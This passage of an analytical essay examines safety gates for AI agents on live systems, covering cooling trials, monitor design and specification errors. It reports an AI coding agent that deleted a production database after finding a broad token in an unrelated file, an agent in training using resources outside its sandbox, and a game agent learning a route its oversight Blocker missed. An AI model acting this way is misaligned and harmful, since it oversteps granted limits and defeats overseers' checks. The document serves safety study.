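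*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, published in 2026, reports in its review of the field that Lazic and colleagues' work on Google's data centres saved 17.9% of cooling costs. Whether that work counts as reinforcement learning depends on the definition. Lazic and colleagues call it reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public source that shows more than predictive control.

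### Six months in two buildings

The clearest case of an agent learning on live infrastructure behind a gate is the pair of cooling trials from the first section. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials, which were run with the equipment company Trane on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent chose 12 settings for the plant that chills the water. In each trial, the agent and the ordinary controls ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The agent trained on records that were updated daily to include its own latest decisions.

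There were two groups of limits. Fifty-nine applied to the settings themselves, such as the highest and lowest permitted water temperature. The agent could never break these, because the program generated only candidate actions that satisfied them, up to 100,000 at a time. Another 24 applied to later sensor readings, which the program had to predict. Several neural networks made each prediction, and the gate kept an action only if

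$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit. Suppose the limit is 27 °C, α is 1 and the average prediction is 26.4 °C. If the disagreement is 0.4 °C, the action passes. If it is 0.8 °C, the gate refuses it.

The agent explored only among actions that passed the gate. On a small share of steps, it favoured actions whose energy use the networks predicted differently, because it could learn most from those. Uncertainty about whether an action would break a limit ruled that action out. Premise 2 requires this separation between what must be known before an action is allowed and what the agent may learn by trying it.

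The agent used 9% less energy than the ordinary controls on the campus and 13% less in the other building. Luo and colleagues report that it met the 24 predicted limits "most of the time", about as often as the ordinary controls did. They had decided in advance to accept a small amount of violation, because no forecast of sensor readings could rule it out. Some violations came from limits so tight that neither controller could meet them. A violation here means that a reading crossed a limit, which is much less serious than a broken chiller.

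Premise 4 also failed in practice. At some steps, the filters removed every candidate, and the team had to find out which limits conflicted and relax them with Trane. Several times, the team found that the ordinary controls had taken an action that the agent's limits forbade. The building managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly, and doing so turned out to be much harder than judging a particular situation.

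The trials were safer partly because the team kept some decisions away from the agent. A chiller was not supposed to start or stop more than once every two hours, so deciding whether to switch one off required a two-hour forecast of demand. The team left that decision to hand-written rules and had the agent plan only 15 minutes ahead. It also left out the order in which chillers take turns, because the effects of that choice last for weeks. The building's own control system checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment. These precautions are sensible, but they limited the trials to exploring settings that act quickly, where mistakes are easiest to reverse.

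The trials support Google's finding about data. The ordinary controls had produced about ten times as many records as the agent, but neural networks trained on those records tended not to learn the effects of actions, so the team eventually trained only on the agent's own data. Savings grew during the trial, although software fixes and cooler autumn weather may explain some of the improvement.

Most of the more recent live results come from agents that were trained on records before they ran. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* also cites a 2025 trial of such an agent in a working data centre, which saved 14–21% of energy. *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) trains an agent on records to control processor power, because training on a live machine could make it unreliable. The agent cut energy use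 on a live system with a tolerable loss of speed. These trials show that a trained agent can control real equipment, but they did not include a test of a gate during exploration.

### How much of the evidence is live

| Trial | System | Did the agent learn behind the gate? | Breaches with the gate on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikou and colleagues | Simulated | Its first training had no gate | 18.4% of states under one operator intent |
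| Aumayr and colleagues | Simulated | Yes | Compared performance, not breaches |
| Malik | Simulated | No | Peak loading 14% over the limit after outages |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated | Yes | Violation score 0.191 before the final check |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Emulated | Yes | Severe overload in 2.3% of runs |
| Duttagupta and colleagues | Emulated | No | Compared reward, not breaches |
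| Lazic and colleagues | Live | Yes, for three hours | Readings near target 85.8% of the time afterwards |
| Luo and colleagues | Live | Yes, for three months at each site | Met predicted limits "most of the time" |

Only the last two trials, both on cooling, had an agent learning on a live system. None of the network or grid results comes from live equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also finds that evidence from deployment in its field has not kept up with the algorithms.

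There is also little live evidence. An agent that decides every five minutes on alternate days for three months makes about 13,000 decisions, so the agents in the two buildings made about 26,000 in total. If none of these decisions caused damage and all were independent, the true rate of damaging decisions could still be as high as one in 8,700, or about one a month for an agent in charge every day. Most of the 26,000 were not exploratory, so the upper limit on the rate for exploratory decisions alone would be higher.

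## Damage when the gate misses an action or misreads the system

Premise 1, that every change passes through the gate, is much harder to meet for software agents than for the controllers in the cooling trials. An agent that can write commands for a cloud service has many more ways around its gate than one that can only choose 12 settings for a cooling plant, and the gate cannot stop a command that never reaches it.

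### How ordinary engineering opens other routes

Complete mediation, a basic principle of computer security since the 1970s, requires a check on every attempt to use or change a system, including during start-up, maintenance and recovery from a fault. He and Yu acknowledge that the guarantees of Sovereign Agentic Loops do not extend to a system that allows any changes to bypass this check.

Engineers often open routes around the gate, usually for good reasons. They create credentials with more power than one job needs, because narrow ones take longer to set up and stop working when the job changes. They leave those credentials on machines that several programs share, where an agent may be able to read them. They also build services that act with their own permissions. For example, an agent may be barred from restarting a server but allowed to edit a settings file. If a deployment service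 restarts the server whenever that file changes, the gate can approve the edit without checking whether it will cause a restart.

Some gates are designed to check only one way of taking an action. In Kubernetes, an operator can set a disruption budget that requires, for example, two of a program's three running copies to stay up. When an administrator empties a machine for repair, Kubernetes refuses to move a copy if that would break the budget. But deleting the copies directly bypasses the budget, according to the Kubernetes documentation. Many teams still treat these budgets as guarantees that a service will stay available, according to Cloud Native Now's *Pod Disruption Budgets*.

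### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was deployed rather than in training, and nothing checked its command before the hosting company, Railway, carried it out.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, describes a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway. This required a token, a secret string that proves a program has permission. The agent found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also allowed every other action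 on the account.

Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

PocketOS had safety rules, but only as text for the model to read. One rule forbade irreversible commands in git, a system that stores versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, it did not cover disks. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion strongly suggests that the instructions did not work as a limit. Crane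 concludes that the provider's interface and token system should enforce limits, since a model can disregard an instruction.

Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command through the API, the interface for other software, had no such period. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

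Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's scope. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Apart from a login scheme for outside apps, none of the listed types limits a token to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. A token limited to the staging environment might have protected the live database, but it could still have let the agent delete disks in staging.

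By 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volume deletions through the API would now also take 48 hours to become final, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway has delayed the deletion of backups too. These changes make the same mistake recoverable, but an account-wide token in a forgotten file still gives access to everything in the account.

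A gate in front of the agent would probably have refused an intent to delete a volume in use, but it would not have been enough on its own. The token would still have been in the file, and Railway would have accepted it from any program. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026), a later gate design, therefore requires that the gate alone hold both the credentials for a system and the network access to it. An agent that finds a stray token then cannot use it, because the agent's commands cannot reach the provider.

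How much this matters for a learning agent depends on its action space. An antenna agent with three moves can never search a disk for a token, but an agent with a command line can, and it explores by running commands whose results it does not know. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a team affiliated with Alibaba, while training a coding agent called ROME with reinforcement learning, found it using computing resources outside the limits of its sandbox for purposes no task had called for. A firewall flagged the activity, and the team traced it to the agent by comparing the firewall's records with the training logs.

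### A check that goes out of date

Premise 2 is that the gate has accurate information about the state of the system and the effect of the action. A gate reads the state, decides and then acts, so its decision can be wrong if the state changes after the gate reads it.

An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 began this way, though no AI was involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the programs that keep the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used database service, up to date. A planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses should receive traffic, and three copies of an enactor apply the plans. Before applying a plan, an enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

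On 19 October, one enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, another enactor applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up of old ones. The delayed enactor then wrote its old plan over the new one, and the clean-up deleted that old plan, which left the service with no addresses. Customers could not connect for nearly three hours, and faults in other services lasted into the next afternoon.

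To avoid interfering with one another, the enactors already changed each record in a transaction, an operation that either completes as a whole or has no effect. But they compared the plans' ages at the start, outside the transaction, so the transaction did not protect against that comparison going out of date.

### Three replicas and two removals

The same weakness can let through two changes that are each harmless alone but together break a rule. Suppose a database runs as three identical replicas, A, B and C, and the operator requires at least two to stay running. To save money, an agent proposes removing A and then removing B. The gate checks both proposals against one snapshot, taken when all three were running, so it approves both and only C is left.

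| Second | Event | Replicas running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gate takes a snapshot | 3 |
| 1 | It checks the removal of A: 3 − 1 = 2, approved | 3 |
| 2 | It checks the removal of B: 3 − 1 = 2, approved | 3 |
| 3 | It sends both commands | 3 |
| 10 | A stops | 2 |
| 11 | B stops | 1 |

The rule was sensible, and each calculation was correct for the snapshot. Taking a fresh snapshot for the second check would not have helped, because A was still running at second 2.

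The remedy with the least overhead is to check again just before sending each command. This shortens the gap between decision and effect but cannot eliminate it. It catches the problem if the command to remove B goes out after A has stopped, but not if both commands go out at second 3. In He and Yu's tests on a laptop-class machine, a full approval, including a last look at the state, took about 5 milliseconds when the rules required one piece of evidence and about 26 when they required eight. Those times exclude fetching the evidence from a remote system, which could take much longer.

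State version numbers can stop the database service from carrying out a command based on an outdated snapshot. The service keeps a number for the group of replicas and raises it with every accepted change. If the number is 7 at the snapshot, the gate sends the command "remove A if the number is still 7". The service compares the numbers and records the removal in one step, and the number becomes 8. The command to remove B also carries a 7, so the service rejects it. The gate then takes a new snapshot, which shows that only two replicas are due to remain, and blocks the removal of B.

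This works only if the service supports conditional commands and the number covers everything the rule depends on. If each replica had its own number, removing A would not change B's, and both commands would succeed. When a rule depends on several services, no single number covers them all, and the services need a way to coordinate. Version numbers also block harmless commands, because any change to the group raises the number, even a new label. The same proposal from an agent in training would then succeed one day and fail the next for reasons unrelated to its choice, which makes learning harder.

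The gate can instead serialise changes, waiting for each to take effect before checking the next. It would then check the removal of B after A had stopped, find two replicas and refuse. This requires no special features from the service, but it slows the gate. If a removal takes ten seconds, the gate can make at most 360 removals an hour in that group. A change that hangs delays all the others until someone decides that it has failed. If that decision is wrong, the old change may still take effect later, as the delayed plan did at Amazon. Serialising also doesn't prevent problems from changes that bypass the gate, such as an engineer's repair or a failed disk.

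In a quicker variant, the gate counts removals that it has approved but that have not finished, as the gate for the server hall counted fan changes that had not yet taken effect. At second 2 it would calculate 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and refuse. But if a removal fails without an error message, it stays in the count and the gate keeps refusing safe changes.

### Dependencies, delays and wrong models

Even an up-to-date snapshot of a system can omit an important dependency. During the outage, customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not run queries with a common type of login anywhere in the world, because a defect made Redshift look up users' groups through a service in Virginia. A gate judging a change to that service would have had to know about this dependency, which probably would not have appeared on any map of the system because it came from a defect.

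Effects can also appear long after the action. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a temporary claim, or lease, on each one and has to renew it every few minutes. Renewal relied on DynamoDB, so when DynamoDB failed, the leases gradually lapsed, although servers already running kept working normally. Once engineers had repaired the addresses, the system tried to renew so many leases that they expired again before it could finish. The engineers had no established procedure for this, and launches of new servers did not return fully to normal until more than eleven hours after the repair. If a gate had approved a change and checked for harm five minutes later, the servers would have appeared healthy.

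In the same outage, a monitoring system began testing new servers before their network settings had reached them. The healthy servers failed the tests, and automatic controls took working capacity out of service. Engineers had to switch the automatic controls off. AWS plans to cap how much capacity one load balancer, the equipment that spreads traffic across servers, can remove in such a case. This would limit the harm even when the readings are wrong.

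A gate with accurate readings can still approve an unsafe action if its model of the system is wrong. In the server hall, the gate's model has the room warming by 1 °C a minute at low fan speed. Suppose a blocked filter has raised this to 1.5 °C. At 25 °C with the fans on low, the agent chooses low again. The gate predicts 27 °C two minutes later, exactly at the limit, and approves the action, but the hall reaches 28 °C. After one minute the gate could detect that the hall is at 26.5 °C instead of the predicted 26 °C, but by then it can't prevent the second minute on low. A safety margin of 0.5 °C a minute, set before the filter blocked, would have covered this error.

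### What Cognitive Admission Control guarantees

Cognitive Admission Control addresses some of these problems by requiring the gate to check evidence before it decides. For each type of action, the operator's rules list the facts the gate needs, the kind of source each must come from and how recent each must be. One illustrative rule for switching a database to its standby copy requires a reading, at most two seconds old, showing that the standby has received all the data. The gate marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown. If any is unknown, it requests the missing evidence before deciding. An approval expires as soon as any of its evidence does, and it works only once, unlike the temporary keys in the earlier designs.

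He and Yu define modelled safety as follows, with i for the intent, s for the snapshot and P for the operator's rules, as in their earlier formula:

$$\mathrm{Safe}_P(i, s) \iff \forall y \in \mathrm{Post}_M(i, s) : \mathrm{Invariant}_P(y)$$

Post is the set of all states that could follow the action, according to the gate's model M of the environment. The invariant is the condition that the rules require every state to meet, such as having two running replicas. An action is safe in this sense if every state in Post meets the invariant.

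The snapshot stands for every state that the model considers compatible with it, so the verdict depends on the model as well as on the snapshot. Suppose the model allows for one replica removal that is under way but not yet visible. A snapshot with three replicas could then mean that three or only two will remain, and removing B could leave two or one. One replica would break the rule, so the removal is not safe. If the model instead assumes that nothing else is changing, removing B can only leave two, and the same removal counts as safe.

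He and Yu prove that the gate approves an action only if it has all the evidence the rules require, and that it sends each approved action at most once. Four further assumptions separate this from safety in the real world:

1. The evidence is true. A signature shows where a reading came from, but a genuine sensor can report a false value.
2. The rules ask for enough. If nobody listed a dependency, the gate will not ask about it.
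3. The model includes the true state and every relevant change that could happen around it.
4. The conditions the gate checked stay true until the action takes effect.

The third and fourth give premise 2 in more detail, and the second is close to premise 3. He and Yu leave all four to whoever installs the gate.

They tested the design on 13 simulated scenarios about switching a database to its standby, with 30 variants of each. The table compares four of the seven versions they ran.

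| Version | Commands sent | Completed without harm | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 390 | 180 | 180 |
| Permissions and a fresh look at the state | 180 | 120 | 30 |
| Full design | 150 | 120 | 0 |
| Full design without the last check before sending | 180 | 120 | 30 |

The last row shows the effect of removing the final re-check. In one scenario, the standby went offline after the gate had collected its evidence, and without the re-check the gate sent the harmful command in all 30 variants. The 30 failures in the second row came from a scenario in which three approvals relied on one faulty source. The full design refused the action in that scenario because it counts how many separate faults it would take to corrupt a decision.

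The zero for the full design is weaker evidence than it appears, because He and Yu built the scenarios around the mechanisms they wanted to test. The scenarios changed the state before the last check and never between the command and its effect, so they did not test the gap in the replica example. Because the design requires evidence, it also refused all 30 variants of a scenario in which the standby was healthy but the evidence was unavailable. It would likewise refuse a learning agent's safe actions whenever a sensor failed.

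### Faults of implementation

One reply is that the idea of a gate is sound and these are faults in how people built their systems. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, took a similar view of the PocketOS incident in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, calling it "an access control failure" rather than a case of a model making things up.

The reply is mostly right about premise 1. PocketOS had no gate, so the incident is not evidence against gating. If anything, it supports enforcing limits outside the model. An operator can give the only working credentials to the gate, block every other network path, and test the setup by trying to change the system from the agent's machine.

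Keeping it that way is difficult because any new tool or temporary password can open another route, and perhaps no single person could notice. Crane did not know what the token could do, and Railway did not know it was in a file that an agent could read. Abdelwahab writes that an agent cannot go rogue through Railway's server for AI tools because the server offers only a fixed set of actions. That is true at best of commands sent through the server, but the PocketOS agent sent its command directly to the API.

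The reply only partly answers premise 2. Amazon's stale check was a bug, and any of the last three remedies would prevent two removals by the agent from leaving only one replica. But disks fail and engineers make repairs without going through the gate, so a live system never fully meets He and Yu's assumption that only the gate can change it. Unknown dependencies and wrong models are even harder to deal with, because even careful builders lack the information they need.

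Exploration makes this worse because it takes the system into conditions where the gate's model has the least data. The gate in the two commercial buildings refused actions when its neural networks disagreed about the result. This works well when a lack of data makes the networks disagree, but networks trained on the same steady records can agree on the same wrong answer. An operator who suspects such gaps can add limits that need no model, such as a cap on how far one action may move a setting. These limits slow exploration, and small steps can still add up to a large change.

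## Damage from permitted actions and from refusals

Damage is possible even if every change passes through the gate, and the gate always has the true state of the system and correctly predicts every action's effect. The operator's limits can leave out a harm that matters, which would break premise 3. A limit can also block an action that would have prevented damage.

### Limits that differ from what the operator meant

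The Ericsson team wrote its operator intents in linear temporal logic. In this notation □ means "at every moment", ◇ means "at some moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Nikou and colleagues describe one intent as "antenna never overshoots and will eventually achieve high coverage and high quality". An antenna overshoots when its signal reaches too far into neighbouring cells. Their formula is

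$$(\Diamond\,\text{covHigh}) \land (\Diamond\,\text{quaHigh}) \land (\Diamond\,\neg\text{osHigh})$$

The last part, about overshooting, requires only that overshooting is not high at some moment. An antenna that overshoots all day except for five minutes satisfies it. The formula that matches the words is

$$(\Diamond\,\text{covHigh}) \land (\Diamond\,\text{quaHigh}) \land (\neg\Diamond\,\text{osHigh})$$

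Only the order of ¬ and ◇ has changed. The error may appear only in the printed paper, but a gate built from the printed formula would let the antenna overshoot.

The formula for the other operator intent, that signal clarity, coverage and quality never deteriorate together, errs in the opposite direction. The left-hand formula below matches the words, and the paper prints the right-hand one:

$$\Box\,\neg(\text{sinrLow} \land \neg\text{quaHigh} \land \neg\text{covHigh}) \qquad\qquad \Box\,(\neg\text{sinrLow} \land \text{quaHigh} \land \text{covHigh})$$

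The printed formula requires all three to be good at every moment. A cell with a clear signal, high quality and low coverage is acceptable under the verbal description but violates the formula.

Such mistakes are common even among people who know the notation. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked on formal methods. Both groups made similar errors, most often when turning an English sentence into a formula, as an operator does when writing a limit. The study began after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining the notation in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

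Asking a colleague to read the formula is a weak check. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules for a simulated game of capture the flag and asked whether a team that followed them would always win. Participants scored 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. They tended to accept the rules they saw, so they did well on sound rules but were wrong more often than right on rules that could lead to a loss. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as a tree made no significant difference. Most participants had little experience with formal logic, so an operator's engineers would probably do better, but those who knew the subject were especially overconfident.

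A language model can write the formula instead. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), more than 96% of model translations into a common planning language were grammatically correct, but on one benchmark only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. Current models probably do better. A deeper problem, according to the survey, is that checking a formula seems to require already having a correct one.

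An engineer who cannot judge the formula can still judge whether a particular day on the network was acceptable. If the engineer describes a day on which the antenna overshoots for all but five minutes, and the formula accepts that day, the mistake is obvious. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a rule system for agents' tools, recommends scenarios written by someone other than the rule's author, along with mutation tests, in which a tester alters a rule to see whether any scenario's result changes. If swapping ¬ and ◇ changes no result, the scenarios are too weak to catch the Ericsson slip. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a simpler check, which confirms that each plain-language requirement has at least one formal rule. This check would have missed the slip, because a rule about overshooting did exist.

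Scenarios cover only situations that somebody has imagined. *PolicyBank* (2026) addresses the gaps by using developers' feedback on an agent's past work to revise how the agent interprets its written rules. This helps with mistakes that do little harm the first time, but on a live system the feedback may arrive after the damage.

### Wear from permitted starts

Some harms build up over many permitted actions. Suppose a compressor lasts for 100,000 starts and must wait at least five minutes between starts. At 20 starts a day, it lasts 5,000 days, or 13.7 years. An agent that discovers it can save a little electricity by cooling in short bursts might start the compressor every six minutes, or 240 times a day. The compressor would then wear out in about 14 months, although the gate correctly approved every start.

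Trying out the short bursts for three hours would use only 30 starts, or 0.03% of the compressor's life, so most of this harm comes from the agent adopting them as a habit.

The operator can add a budget for compressor starts, which the gate enforces with a counter. A yearly budget of 7,300 starts averages 20 a day, but an agent making 240 a day would use it up in a month. The gate would then refuse every start until the next year, which would be worse for the servers than a worn compressor. A daily allowance avoids this, and it can carry over unused starts for hot days.

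Another option is to subtract the cost of wear from the reward. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) trains an agent to run a heat pump and charges it €0.0133 for each start, which spreads the €2,000 cost of a new compressor over 150,000 starts. At that price, the agent would start the pump 240 times a day if doing so saved more than €3.19 a day on electricity. This is sensible if the price covers everything a failure costs, but €2,000 does not account for the house being cold while the owner waits for a repair.

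The charge also counts only starts, so a compressor that never stops incurs no charge for wear. Running continuously is often right for a heat pump that can run at part power, but a single-speed machine running day and night would waste electricity and wear out its bearings. Of these two harms, the reward includes only the electricity cost.

Operators may know that an action causes damage without knowing what limit to set on it. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot et al., 2025) is a benchmark for power-grid control developed with grid operators. Its simulator limits how often an agent can act on the same line, to avoid wearing out equipment, but the paper notes that engineers still debate how often each component can switch safely. The benchmark's reward includes practically no penalty for switching, since it only means operating a switch remotely. The agent therefore has no reason to stay below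 the limit, and nothing else protects the switches if the limit is too high.

### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

Different actions can also combine to cause harm that none causes alone. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can read events, change them and send emails. The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as the user agreed, but discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues.

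Permission checks would allow all three steps. Waiting for one change to finish before checking the next would have prevented the harm in the earlier example of two replica removals, but it would not help here, because the harm depends on what information the agent carried from the calendar into the email.

Listing every dangerous sequence is impractical. An agent with 50 kinds of action has 2,500 possible ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples. Doshi and colleagues instead start from the losses, using a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers also use in aviation. An analyst lists the people the system affects and what each of them values, then works out which losses would matter and which behaviour could cause them. The user values privacy, so private details in an email are a loss. The colleagues value notice of changes, so moving a meeting without telling them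 is a loss too. The analyst then turns these into rules of four kinds:

| Kind of rule | Calendar example |
|---|---|
| Always block | Private information going into an email |
| Always require | One email to each attendee after a meeting moves |
| Allow without asking | The first email to each attendee about a change |
| Ask the user | Whether an email may include a private detail |

These rules can conflict. Blocking all emails once the agent has read the calendar would be the most cautious way to protect privacy, but the agent could then never move a meeting, because it has to read the calendar to find a clash and has to send an email whenever it moves a meeting. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

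They checked their approach with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings and notify people. The test covered a formal model, not a working agent. The rules also depend on each tool labelling its data correctly, so they would still allow the leak if a calendar marked a private appointment as public.

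The same method applies to infrastructure. Suppose an agent saves storage by keeping backups for one day instead of 30. The next day it deletes a table that seems unused, which the rules permit because a recent backup exists. A day later that backup expires, and the data is gone. An analyst who started from the loss, customer data that nobody can restore, would require a backup to remain for 30 days after any deletion. A gate that predicts outcomes far enough ahead could enforce this without a rule for each sequence, but only if somebody had identified the loss and the gate's model included backup expiry.

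### Effects that nobody measures

The gate can check only what its description of the system includes. Suppose an agent decides how often a web service refreshes its cached data, and is rewarded for the service's speed. Refreshing every second instead of every minute makes pages load slightly faster, but it also sends 60 times as many requests to a database that other teams share, which slows their services. The agent might also raise the cloud bill, or copy personal data to a country where the company may not keep it. If the limits cover only the web service's own processor, memory and speed, the gate approves all of this.

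Learning makes the problem worse than random error would. Suppose each extra refresh per minute cuts loading time by a tenth of a millisecond. If nothing else affects the reward, it is highest at the maximum permitted refresh rate. An agent choosing rates at random would sometimes overload the database, but an agent that has learned its task well would do so constantly. Training reinforces any harmful action that improves the measured goal even slightly, if the reward doesn't penalise the harm.

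Researchers have looked for general penalties that would cover harms nobody has listed. One idea is to penalise changes that the agent cannot undo. A plain test of reversibility treats deleting one backup and deleting all of them alike, since neither can be undone. The method in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) also measures how much the agent has put out of reach:

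$$d = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s', s) - R(s_t, s),\; 0\big)$$

Here s_t is the current state, and s′ is the state the system would be in if the agent had just done nothing. S is the set of all states, and R(x, s) measures how easily the system can get from x to s, from 0 (never) to 1 (immediately).

Suppose, for simplicity, that S contains only four states, the database as it stood on each of the last four days, and that R is 1 for a state while its backup exists. Deleting one backup makes one of the four states unreachable, so d is 1/4. Deleting all four makes d equal to 1. If a backup expires by itself, it is missing from both s_t and s′, so the agent receives no penalty.

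Nobody can list every state of a real network. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) avoids the need for such a list by learning a function of the state that tends to increase as the system changes in ways that are hard to reverse. The agent then receives a penalty for actions that increase this function.

These penalties would discourage many harms that an operator forgot to list, but like the gate, they miss harms that the description of the system leaves out. If the description does not include who has seen a file, for example, a leak changes nothing that the penalty measures. Reversible changes can also be harmful, as when an hour-long outage leaves every machine as it was. Some useful actions, such as sending a customer an email, cannot be undone. Instead of penalizing irreversible changes, an operator could have the gate approve changes that have a known undo procedure and send the others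 to a person.

### When a person judges each action

People can recognise harms they haven't specified in advance. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used this ability in *Trial without Error* to train agents on three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a human watched every frame and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe, such as losing a life. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

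In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple, agents whose catastrophic actions were blocked caused none and still learned to play well. Agents that were penalized but not blocked kept causing catastrophes throughout. Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to forgetting: once an agent had learned to avoid the danger, it rarely encountered it, and its network gradually lost what it had learned. The chance that one trained agent would choose a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. This is another reason to keep the gate in place after training.

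The method failed in Road Runner, where the player runs away from a coyote. Agents without a gate often learn to die on purpose at a particular moment so they can repeat the first level, where they score more than on the second. The Blocker initially prevented this, but after 16 million frames the agent began waiting for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the picture looked unlike the examples the Blocker had learned from. The Blocker allowed it, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

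The agent could do this without understanding the Blocker. Random exploration led it to a way of dying that the Blocker permitted, and because dying that way earned points, the agent learned to repeat it. The human overseer's only error was to mislabel some of the 20,000 training frames. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting those labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001. That was a fiftyfold reduction from the rate of 0.005 without oversight, but the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames.

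Keeping the human in place would avoid the Blocker's errors but take too much time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours needed to train a Blocker as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t_human is the time a person needs to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames for each catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. But ρ was that low only because a beginner attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. An agent that has already trained in a simulator, as most agents on live infrastructure would have, would be like the experienced player. A human could still review an agent that acts only every five minutes, though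 the harm would have to be visible at the time. Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that a last-moment change of action could avoid, which excludes slow harms such as wear.

### When refusing does the damage

The gates in the earlier sections usually refuse an action when they are unsure. Refusing is safe only if doing nothing is safe. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) gives an example from a simulated power grid in which one line is overloaded. If the agent does nothing, the line switches off and its current overloads three others. Those switch off too, and the whole grid loses power. Rearranging the connections at one substation prevents the outage.

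*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured the harm from doing nothing on a simulated grid with 14 substations. The table shows the share of the scenario's time steps that each controller survived, both in ordinary operation and when a simulated opponent disconnected lines.

| Controller | Ordinary operation | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
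| Simulates every option one step ahead and picks the best | 100% | 9.0% |
| Trained agent | 87.3% | 4.7% |

Doing nothing is still the right choice most of the time. In the systems the survey covers, the agent typically acts only when a line reaches about 95% of its capacity, because needless switching makes a healthy grid less stable. Refusals are therefore mostly harmless when the grid is healthy but dangerous in an emergency, when more of the available actions come close to a limit and a cautious gate refuses more of them.

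An overly strict limit can block a safe repair. The gateway rule in an earlier section allows changes only on weekdays during working hours, presumably so that engineers are around to handle problems. If a database's disk starts to fill up on a Saturday, the gate will refuse the agent's proposal to add storage, and the database may stop before Monday. The Ericsson formula that requires clarity, coverage and quality to be good at every moment could have a similar effect. A cell that already has poor coverage breaks the formula whatever the agent does, so a gate that enforced it literally would rate the tilt that repairs the cell no higher than any other.

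Two sensible limits can also conflict, leaving no allowed action. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of a pump that keeps water out of a mine. The pump must run when the water is high to prevent flooding, but must stay off when there is methane because it may cause an explosion. The starting rules assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the gate must break one of the limits, and its behaviour is undefined.

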